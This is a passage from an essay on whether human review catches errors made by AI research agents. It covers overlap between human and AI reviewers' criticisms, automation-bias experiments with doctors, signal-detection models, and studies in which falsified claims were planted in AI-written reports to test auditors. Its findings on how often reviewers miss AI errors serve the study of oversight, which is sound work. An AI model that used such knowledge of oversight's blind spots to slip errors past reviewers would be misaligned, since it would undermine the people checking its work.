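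This result concerns a scientist who combines two estimates, whereas a reviewer approves or rejects a summary. But it means that the general observation that people and models differ isn't enough to support premise 2. The overlap also has to be small relative to what each judge adds.

### Criticisms of published papers

More direct evidence comes from studies that compare what human and AI reviewers say about the same scientific work. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the first reports by the journals' own reviewers. Agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early manuscripts, with access to supplementary files and code where available. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each one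 was correct, whether it was significant and whether it had enough evidence.

On average, 60.0% of the GPT-5.2 reviewer's criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated best on each paper. But the GPT-5.2 reviewer's criticisms were correct less often (86.2% against 92.3%). The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. This limit may have helped the AI reviewers, since a reviewer with room for only five points will tend to leave out the trivial ones, though Kim, Yoon and colleagues regard it as a stricter bar. Across all papers, the scientists gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the top-rated people and 259 to those from the GPT-5.2 reviewer.

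The quality scores provide little evidence about premise 2, which depends on whether the human and AI reviewers raised different problems. The AI reviewers made some criticisms that no human reviewer raised. These were 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and the scientists considered about 82% of them correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the criticisms that people made, and 59% of the human criticisms that passed all three tests.

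Kim, Yoon and colleagues also paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and checked whether both made the same point about the same part of the paper. This was true of about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3% from two people, and 5% from a person and an AI reviewer. These percentages depend partly on how many criticisms each reviewer listed, because two long lists produce many pairs that don't match. With lists of average length, a criticism by one AI reviewer had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI reviewer's list, and a criticism by a person had roughly 0.3 in another person's. By this measure, the overlap among AI reviewers was about three times the overlap among people, rather than the six or seven times calculated from the percentages.

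An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given person's criticisms and another person raised 26%, which is a more useful comparison for choosing a reviewer. By this measure, a person and an AI reviewer differed about as much as two people did. Two AI reviewers differed much less, which is a good reason to have a person check an AI system's work.

Some of the AI reviewers' mistakes also differed from the human reviewers' mistakes. The GPT-5.2 reviewer objected that the researchers behind a particle physics paper had not published everything needed to reproduce their analysis. An expert replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep this material internally and nobody expects them to release it with a paper. The Claude reviewer complained that the researchers behind an air pollution paper had not corrected a known bias in their climate models, although the methods section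 described the correction. A specialist who had read that section would be unlikely to make this complaint.

These weaknesses may not disappear quickly. On a benchmark that Kim, Yoon and colleagues built from the same material, Claude Opus 4.5 raised 38.4% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests, and the later Opus 4.7 raised 39.0%. Models after Opus 4.7 may do better, but these results support premise 1, because a second AI model would have missed most of the good points that people raised.

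### Reviews of data analyses

The trial agent's errors may lie in its code, which human reviewers often don't read. One of the scientists in the *Nature*-family study admired an AI reviewer for checking the code and said that regularly doing this would take too much time. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) studied work in which checking the code makes a large difference. They used 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan, in which students fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of an infection, to data. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same reports and code.

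On average, each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews. The agents were better than the human reviewers at finding code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. In one epidemic model, the rate at which people lost immunity was supposed to depend on how many had recovered, but the code used the number currently infected. All four agents noticed this and the human reviewers did not. In another project, the code treated the number of people currently infected as the number of new cases. The students suspected a problem with how the model handled noise, but only the agents found the cause.

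People were better than the agents at judging what results meant. Of 271 problems that the human reviewers raised and all four agents missed, 79 concerned the argument and 77 the interpretation of results. For example, when the fit to the data was almost equally good whatever value a parameter took, human reviewers recognized that the data could not determine the parameter. The agents could check whether such a calculation was correct but did not assess what it meant for the scientific question. Giving three of the agents written guidance on how to review this kind of analysis changed which problems they looked for but did not clearly change how much their reviews overlapped with the human ones.

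The study has several limits. The human reviewers were students, and AI agents decided which criticisms matched. When Lee and colleagues checked those decisions, they found 75% clearly right and 7% wrong, with the rest open to dispute. They verified only a selection of the AI findings, so some problems that only the agents raised may not have been real.

If the same pattern holds for the drug trial, an AI reviewer would be more likely to find swapped group labels in the code, and a scientist would be more likely to ask whether a small improvement justifies another experiment. This favours using both, because a rule that requires only the scientist's approval would leave the code to someone less likely than the AI to read it.

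However, both studies used work by people. An AI reviewer might find fewer errors in an AI agent's work than in a student's, because two AI systems are more likely than an AI system and a person to share a blind spot. Neither study measured this, and neither shows how many errors no reviewer found.

### An error that both have learned

Suppose the trial summary reports that side effects did not differ significantly between the groups and concludes that the drug is safe. The trial was too small to detect such a difference, so the conclusion does not follow. Researchers often make this mistake in published papers, and the agent and the scientist may both have learned it there. A second model trained on much of the same text would probably accept the conclusion too. Requiring human approval adds almost no protection against this error, even if the errors of people and models have a low correlation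 on average.

Tentative evidence suggests that models pick up human biases. Spiro sorted forecasting questions into five topics and compared how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of "yes". On technology questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, both overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. Across the five topics, the correlation between the models' and the community's overestimates on these earlier questions was 0.87. With only five topics, this could be due to chance, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28.

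A reviewer can catch a shared error by knowing something that the common sources get wrong. The students in the study by Lee and colleagues had recently taken an advanced statistics course. They noticed contradictory conclusions drawn from the same p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. All four agents had missed the contradiction. A statistician would therefore probably be a better reviewer of the safety claim than a scientist chosen only for being human.

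### An error that people don't recognize

The opposite case is an error that the scientist would never make, such as inventing a reference. A scientist who searched for related trials by hand would not come back with a paper that doesn't exist, so premise 2 seems to hold perfectly here. But the scientist who reads the summary may miss the error, because they haven't done that search and an invented reference looks like a real one.

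Legal questions provide a similar example. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. Relevance and correctness scores also tended to run in opposite directions (rank correlation −0.46), so a reader who trusts an answer because it addresses the question well is relying on a poor sign of correctness.

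Manrique and colleagues did not test whether readers notice these errors, but they point out that lawyers and judges in several countries have copied AI-generated text, including citations of laws and cases that don't exist, into briefs and rulings without checking it. Lawyers and judges would know how to look up a law and would be unlikely to invent one.

Like kappa, r describes judges who each do the task separately. A low r is therefore only weak evidence that a scientist who just reads the result will catch the agent's errors, because people can overlook errors they would not make themselves. For example, a scientist would almost never invent a reference but might almost always overlook one that the agent invented.

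Human review can catch an agent's errors only if the scientist's blind spots differ at least partly from the agent's. The scientist also needs a way to discover the errors, such as searching for the reference, opening the code or analysing the data again. Even then, a scientist who has already read the agent's conclusion may be drawn towards it, and the two will then share more errors than if each had worked alone.

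## Why reviewers over-trust AI outputs

A scientist who reads the drug-trial summary before looking at any data already has the agent's answer in mind. Premise 4 requires the scientist to judge that answer instead of deferring to it. Researchers first described this kind of deference among pilots, and most of the recent experiments have tested doctors and nurses, so applying the findings to scientists takes some extrapolation.

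### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias can mean going along with a system's recommendation, or with its failure to flag a problem, despite other available evidence. Suppose the trial summary has an appendix that lists 20 excluded patients, 18 of whom took the drug and left because of side effects. A scientist who reads the appendix but still approves the summary because the agent concluded that the drug works shows automation bias.

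The same signature can have other causes. If the agent supplied no list of exclusions, the scientist didn't know about them, and premise 3 fails rather than premise 4. A scientist who has the list but lacks the training to see the problem also lacks knowledge and isn't showing bias. And if the agent was right in 499 of its last 500 summaries and the follow-up is cheap, approving without opening the appendix may be justified reliance, although it will occasionally let an error through.

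How much a person trusts an AI system can differ from how much they rely on it. A scientist can trust an agent and still check every reference, or distrust it and sign off because a deadline is near. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, observed this difference among 20 radiology residents. The residents read invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for right estimates and 2 for wrong ones, so the residents often sensed that something was wrong. Yet when they classified the findings correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still followed that estimate in choosing what to do next 19.4% of the time.

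van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, separates two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The scientist would commit the first by accepting an unfounded conclusion, and the second by overlooking side effects that appear in the data but not in the summary. Omission errors are probably harder to guard against, because the summary contains no statement to doubt.

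### Failing to see an error and accepting too readily

A low detection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is deferring. The signal detection measures introduced at the start, sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c, lower for a reviewer who is readier to reject), help to separate the possibilities. Together they determine the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F:

D = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

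where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The table gives two invented reviewers who each catch 40% of wrong summaries.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong summaries rejected | 40% | 40% |
| Right summaries rejected | 30% | 2% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| Criterion c | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Wrong summaries rejected if c moves to 0 | 55% | 82% |
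| Right summaries rejected if c moves to 0 | 45% | 18% |

Suppose reviewer A can barely tell good summaries from bad ones, while reviewer B can tell them apart but rejects a summary only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. A warning about automation bias, of the kind Article 14 of the AI Act encourages, might double B's detection rate. The same warning would mostly make A reject more summaries, both good and bad, so A needs better training or more information instead.

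How ready to accept should a reviewer be? Let e again be the share of summaries that are wrong. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the reviewer should reject a summary when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong summary as from a right one, where

β = [(1 − e)/e] × (cost of rejecting a right summary / cost of accepting a wrong one).

In this model the best criterion is c = ln β / d′. The scientist in the first example has a d′ of 1.5. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and accepting a wrong summary is as bad as rejecting a right one, β is 49 and the best criterion is about 2.6. The scientist should then reject only about 3% of the wrong summaries, because rejecting more would mostly add false alarms. If accepting a wrong summary is 50 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is close to zero, and the scientist should catch about 78% of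 the wrong summaries while rejecting about 23% of the right ones.

A reviewer who approves nearly every AI output may be behaving reasonably. Reviewers are biased when they accept outputs more readily than the error rate and the consequences of a mistake justify. A decision that exposes patients to a drug justifies little readiness to accept.

A simulation with Spanish family doctors illustrates a shift in the criterion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 consultations, and the assistant ran hidden in the other 120.

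| | Suggestions shown | Suggestions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| d′, counting disagreement as rejection | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| c, counting disagreement as rejection | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Seeing the suggestions raised the doctors' agreement with them by about 17 percentage points, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, so the doctors were hardly better at telling which ones deserved agreement. This is only an illustration, since doctors who did not see the suggestions had none to reject, and the rise in agreement with wrong suggestions could be due to chance (P = 0.09). One of the researchers is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

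The doctors still benefited overall, because the assistant was right more often than wrong. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the suggestions and 65% without. Automation bias can therefore occur even when average results improve. But a reviewer's job is to stop wrong outputs, and the doctors appeared to do worse when the suggestions were wrong.

*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* also reports that physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. Their criterion, as this report uses the term, was above zero.

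### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In most experiments on automation bias, researchers insert errors on purpose. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

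Sánchez also describes a test of omission errors by Taib and colleagues (2026). Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. The examinations included cancers that the AI had missed.

The trial closest to the case of the scientist and the summary tested how doctors respond to errors in ChatGPT's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of AI training. They came from several institutions in Pakistan, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on the trial. One group could consult error-free advice on six written cases, while the other group's advice contained serious errors in three of the six. The newsletter AI-Rx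 reports the two groups' average scores.

| Participants | Wrong advice | Comparison | Score in comparison | Score with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 40 cases | Right advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 12 of 40 | Right advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 12 of 40 | Right advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
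| Taib: screening readers, missed cancers only | More than in practice | No AI | 71% | 39% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents, choice of next step | Half | Right advice | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents, choice of next step | Half | Right advice | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Qazi and colleagues: trained doctors, all six cases | 3 of 6 | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% |

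The largest falls in the table compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't measure how much worse people did than they would have alone. Right advice may have lifted the inexperienced radiologists to 79.7% from a much lower level. Taib and colleagues also tested the same readers without AI and still found a large fall with wrong advice, but they had only ten readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

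The average scores of the two groups of trained doctors differed by 11.6 points (AI-Rx also reports a reduction of 14 points, perhaps after statistical adjustment). The score covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The doctors could choose whether to consult the model and could reject its suggestions, much like the scientist with the summary. Since every doctor had received the training, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

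The largest experiment is the nursing study of misleading predictions mentioned earlier, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which tested 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. Accurate predictions did help them recognize patients who were close to an emergency. Because so few participants were qualified nurses, the result applies mainly to students.

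Experience protected the advanced residents almost completely but the very experienced radiologists only partly, perhaps because their tasks differed. The residents read written findings, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who understood the findings could easily see that such an estimate didn't fit. The radiologists had to interpret an image, and ten correct suggestions had already given them a reason to trust the product. The trial summary may be closer to the radiologists' task, because a conclusion based on badly chosen exclusions can still look plausible.

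### Why people follow wrong advice

One cause is anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first answer they see and adjust too little for later evidence. A scientist who first reads an AI's conclusion that a drug worked may see the trial's dropouts as a minor complication, but might have started with the dropouts if given the raw table first.

Fluent and confident wording may also lead reviewers to over-trust AI outputs, since people often take a colleague's hesitation as a sign of doubt. The evidence for this is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warning about fluency to viewpoint and survey-based papers, and Sánchez found no direct test of whether fluent text makes automation bias more common. Fluency is evidently not needed for a large effect, because the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only a suggested category.

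A third possible cause is that the system has been right so far, even though past success is a poor guide to how a jagged system will do on its next task. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, but they had no comparison group that skipped this stage, so their experiment can't show how much the good record contributed. An experiment described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* provides some evidence against this cause, because the order in which physicians saw right and wrong suggestions made no difference to whether they accepted later ones.

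The difficulty of checking outputs is a better-supported explanation. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify independently. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that ease of checking could explain why AI assistance has worked well in mammography and colonoscopy. In those procedures the system points to a spot and the doctor can look at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one.

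Automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, provide an example from practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10%. They apparently rejected it in the rest, which is better than most of the experimental results, probably because they had the tracing itself and a trained person can read it quickly.

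The scientist would need much longer to check the trial agent's exclusions. If each check takes a day and one summary in 50 is wrong, even perfect checking would take about 50 working days for each error found. Skipping the check may be defensible for a cheap computer simulation but a bad choice for a trial on patients, and a scientist who gets used to skipping it for simulations is likely to do the same for trials.

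Finally, people who stop doing a task lose their skill at it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. The operator's job becomes watching a system that seldom fails. People are bad at doing this for long periods, and the operator also loses the skills that come from running the system by hand. When the system does fail, the situation is usually abnormal and demands more skill than the ordinary work did.

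Bainbridge also noticed that if a computer has replaced a person because it makes better decisions, that person is poorly placed to tell whether a particular decision is right, and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. A scientist who reads two pages about an analysis they could no longer do themselves is in the same position.

Direct evidence that using AI erodes skill comes mainly from one study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can lower unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, because a change in the patients or the season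 could also explain a fall over such a short time. Sánchez's interpretation fits the study's before-and-after design better. Nobody yet knows whether scientists who delegate their statistics to AI lose skill in the same way.

Anchoring or an AI system's good record can raise a capable reviewer's criterion for flagging an error, so the reviewer accepts outputs too readily. Lost practice would instead lower sensitivity, because a reviewer who has forgotten how to do the analysis is less able to tell errors from correct outputs, and greater suspicion would not restore that ability.

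### What artificial error rates leave uncertain

Researchers insert many errors into the advice because they need enough of them to measure a response. In the experiments that state a rate, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong. These high rates exaggerate the total harm. If the inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would rate 78.5% of mammograms correctly. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the figure is about 62%.

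Reviewers would probably behave differently in practice than in the experiments. Frequent errors give participants reason to be suspicious, while reviewers who rarely see errors have reason to accept AI outputs more readily. The share of errors that reviewers miss could therefore be higher in practice. Real consequences might have the opposite effect, since a radiologist deciding about an actual patient has more reason to check again. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead qualified people, but not how often it does so in daily work.

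The experimenters also inserted the errors themselves, and a mammogram placed in the wrong category is a mistake that a colleague could make. None of these experiments tested something like an otherwise correct report with swapped group labels, so they provide little evidence on whether people are more or less likely to accept non-human errors than human ones. Some non-human errors would be obvious to a reviewer who saw them, but others occur where a reviewer sees no need to look.

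Deference to machines may also not differ much from deference to people. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A scientist may therefore defer to an AI agent out of the same habits that lead them to defer to colleagues.

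A large trial in Sweden assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screening rounds numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If readers had often overlooked cancers because the AI did not flag them, the rate of these later cancers should have been higher with AI. It wasn't, although the extra cancers found with AI could have hidden some of these misses.

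### Independence and under-reliance

A trial in two Chinese hospitals found no sign that doctors copied a language model's output. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first using a chatbot. The chatbot took a history and produced a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Tao and colleagues tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did no better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the groups in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the model's output.

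The trial by Tao and colleagues gives weaker evidence about automation bias. The specialists read the model's report on the patient's phone, which Tao and colleagues chose to prevent copying, and spent about 15 seconds on it. The reports substantially agreed with the specialists' notes on diagnosis in two thirds of the cases, and most of the rest had no note to compare. A doctor who accepted a correct suggestion would often have written the same note anyway. Deference would show up mainly when the model was wrong, and the comparison did not separate those cases. The trial does suggest that doctors copy less when the text is inconvenient to copy.

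Other studies have found people relying on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians who adopted its answers would have done much better. Those with access may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their own first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

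People who overrate their own skill seem especially prone to trusting AI too little. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logical reasoning problems along with AI advice, and those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the advice too little. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also mention evidence that senior clinicians sometimes reject a correct AI alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

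In the drug-trial case, a scientist who under-relies on the AI misses good leads by rejecting sound summaries. Under-reliance doesn't cancel out over-reliance, and the same reviewer can show both. A clinician might dismiss a correct warning about side effects, which they feel qualified to judge, and accept a faulty exclusion rule because they don't feel qualified to question the code. Their overall approval rate could still look reasonable. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones case by case, so a general increase or decrease in trust can't produce it.

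### Whether a whole field can overestimate its understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett extend the concern from single reviewers to scientific communities. They argue that AI tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Researchers may mistake a system's accurate predictions for an explanation of a phenomenon. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think a tool is objective when it reflects the standpoint of the people who built it and the data it was trained on.

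Messeri and Crockett expect these illusions to reinforce one another as a field adopts the same tools. Questions and methods that suit AI would crowd out others, leaving fewer people who approach a problem differently enough to notice what is missing. Suppose most laboratories studying one class of drugs use agents that drop patients with side effects. A scientist who carefully checks the trial summary against earlier trials would find that it fits them well, but the check would only confirm the shared mistake.

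The evidence comes mainly from experiments on individuals. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips lower after trying to explain how the devices work. Sloman and Rabb (2016) found that people rated their understanding of an invented natural phenomenon higher when told that scientists had explained it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that people who had searched the internet for explanations became more confident that they could explain unrelated things.

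These results make it plausible that a scientist will mistake an agent's knowledge for their own. They don't show that a whole field will make the same mistake, because fields have safeguards that individuals lack, such as rival groups who want to prove each other wrong. Messeri and Crockett's paper makes an argument but doesn't measure a field before and after it adopted AI. Their claim is strongest where rivals use similar systems. Kohli's results suggest that even laboratories that choose different models may share many of the same errors.

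## How many errors human reviewers catch

A scientist who judges the drug-trial summary independently of the agent can still miss its errors. Long before AI systems wrote papers, medical journals tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers noticed. The planted errors were ones that people make, so these experiments give a baseline for reviewers who know roughly what to look for.

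### Errors planted in human-written papers

In one early experiment, researchers wrote 10 major and 13 minor errors into a manuscript and sent it to 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, who added eight errors to a paper. No reviewer found more than five.

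The *BMJ* ran a larger experiment with three reports of randomized trials, each containing nine major errors. It invited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, or 29% to 33%.

That is close to the one-third catch rate of the weaker reviewer in the earlier calculation with 1,000 claims. The calculation also assumed that this reviewer rejects 10% of correct claims. Counting the planted errors that reviewers catch can't test that assumption, because it doesn't show how often they object to correct claims.

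The *BMJ* reviewers differed widely in how many errors they caught. On the paper where they found an average of 2.58, the standard deviation was 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. So some reviewers were much better than others, or tried much harder, and we learn little from a reviewer's sign-off unless we know who the reviewer was.

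These rates describe single errors, but an editor has to decide about a whole paper. A reviewer with a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors would notice at least one about 95% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because weaker reviewers miss many of the errors. One serious flaw can be enough to reject a paper, and a reviewer who has found two has little reason to list the other seven. The experiments may therefore understate how many errors reviewers can notice.

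A flawed trial summary is harder to catch when it has only one serious error, such as group labels the agent has swapped, because the reviewer has only one chance to notice a problem. At the *BMJ* rate, reviewers would pass about seven in ten such summaries.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of reporting deficiencies, or missing information, in published randomized trials. Peer reviewers had identified only a fifth of them. Missing information may be harder to notice than a wrong statement because there is no sentence to question. If the trial agent left out its list of excluded patients, reviewers might miss the omission for the same reason.

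In another study, *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports to look for contradictions, such as a total that doesn't match the numbers above it. A senior scientist then went over the reports. They counted a discrepancy only if all four agreed that nothing in the report could explain it, and they found 479.

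| Who noticed the discrepancy | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the three scientists | 299 | 62% |
| Two of the three | 78 | 16% |
| All three | 69 | 14% |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 | 7% |

By these counts, the three scientists found an average of about 46% of the known discrepancies. Their real detection rate must be lower, because the known discrepancies exclude those that all four missed. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to spot and the three had worked independently, the counts would imply that about 590 existed and that each scientist found about 37% of them. If some were harder to spot than others, the true share is lower still.

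This is a favourable case for human review, because a reader can find a contradiction without seeing the data or code, and these scientists were looking only for contradictions. They spent a median of 23 minutes on each report. Even so, all three noticed the same discrepancy only 14% of the time, so when one careful reader finds no problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

### A paper written by an AI agent

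The nearest equivalent for AI-generated work comes from Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*. They built a research agent, also called DiscoveryAgent, that tests one hypothesis after another and records every query, result and version of its code. In one run, the agent was developing a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function. Queen and colleagues had an AI system write up the first five rounds of this work as an academic paper.

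They then used language models to propose 75 ways of misrepresenting the results. They dropped duplicates and changes that nobody could realistically find in the time allowed. They also dropped those rated easy to find, because most were large and obvious. A language model wrote the remaining 36 errors into the paper.

Eight machine-learning researchers had one hour each to review this paper. Queen and colleagues randomly gave four of them only the paper and the agent's code. These four could search the code for keywords but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the agent's full record and an AI audit tool, which could answer questions about the record and point to relevant files but could not change anything.

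| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported by the four reviewers | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors found per reviewer | 0.7% | 9.7% |

Queen and colleagues used a language model to determine which reported problems matched a planted error. The model gave the same result in all five runs for 53 of the 54 problems, and the researchers settled the doubtful cases themselves.

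The experiment had only eight reviewers, so it supports a conclusion about whether the tool helps but hardly any about how much. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. If every reviewer with the tool found more errors than every reviewer without it, chance alone would produce that result only once in 70 times, which makes a real benefit likely. But the headline claim that reviewers with the tool found 14 times as many errors depends on a single match by one person in the other group, and a second match would have halved that figure.

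The experiment also can't separate the effect of the record from that of the AI tool for searching it, because the second group received both. Scientists today often have access to an AI tool, so reviewers barred from using one may not represent ordinary practice well. Some of the planted errors misrepresented the agent's logs, which the first group never saw.

Queen and colleagues had removed the easiest errors, and an hour for 36 errors allows less than two minutes for each, so the 0.7% rate does not show that people miss nearly all the errors AI systems make. The first group's other 20 reported problems may have included both false alarms and real mistakes that the agent or its AI writer had made before anyone planted errors. Queen and colleagues counted only reports that matched planted errors, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

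The better-equipped reviewers had the complete record and a capable assistant, and they still missed about 90% of the planted errors. This may be the most worrying result for a laboratory that relies on review. The reviewers did not simply defer to the assistant, though. When it reported a statistical inconsistency, one reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers, and the assistant withdrew its claim.

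### What the reviewer can see

Under premise 3, the reviewer must see enough of the work to notice an error. A second experiment by Queen and colleagues tests this more directly by changing only the judge's access to the work. The judge was an AI system, so the result bears on whether the available information makes it possible to notice an error, not on whether people would notice it.

In one experiment, researchers took 50 claims from a report that DiscoveryAgent had written about classifying variable stars. They falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat, or describing a validation test that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, first using the agent's record and then using only the report.

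They scored it with F1, which combines recall (the share of false claims it flagged, our detection rate) and precision (the share of its flags that were right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. Half the claims were false, so flags placed at random would be right half the time. If between 50% and 100% of the AI judge's flags were right, it flagged only about 15% to 18% of the false claims without the record and at least 93% with it. A judge that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the record the AI judge mostly let false claims pass or called them uncertain.

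A judge who sees only a report can catch a false claim if it contradicts something else in the report or something the judge already knows. If the agent reports 94% accuracy when the true figure is 76%, the false figure may contradict neither. The scientist with the two-page summary is in the same position, and reading the summary more carefully would not help much.

Having the record is not always enough either. Queen and colleagues repeated the test on the output of two other research agents, whose records were less organized. In one report they raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the true value was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In another report they deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence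 was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

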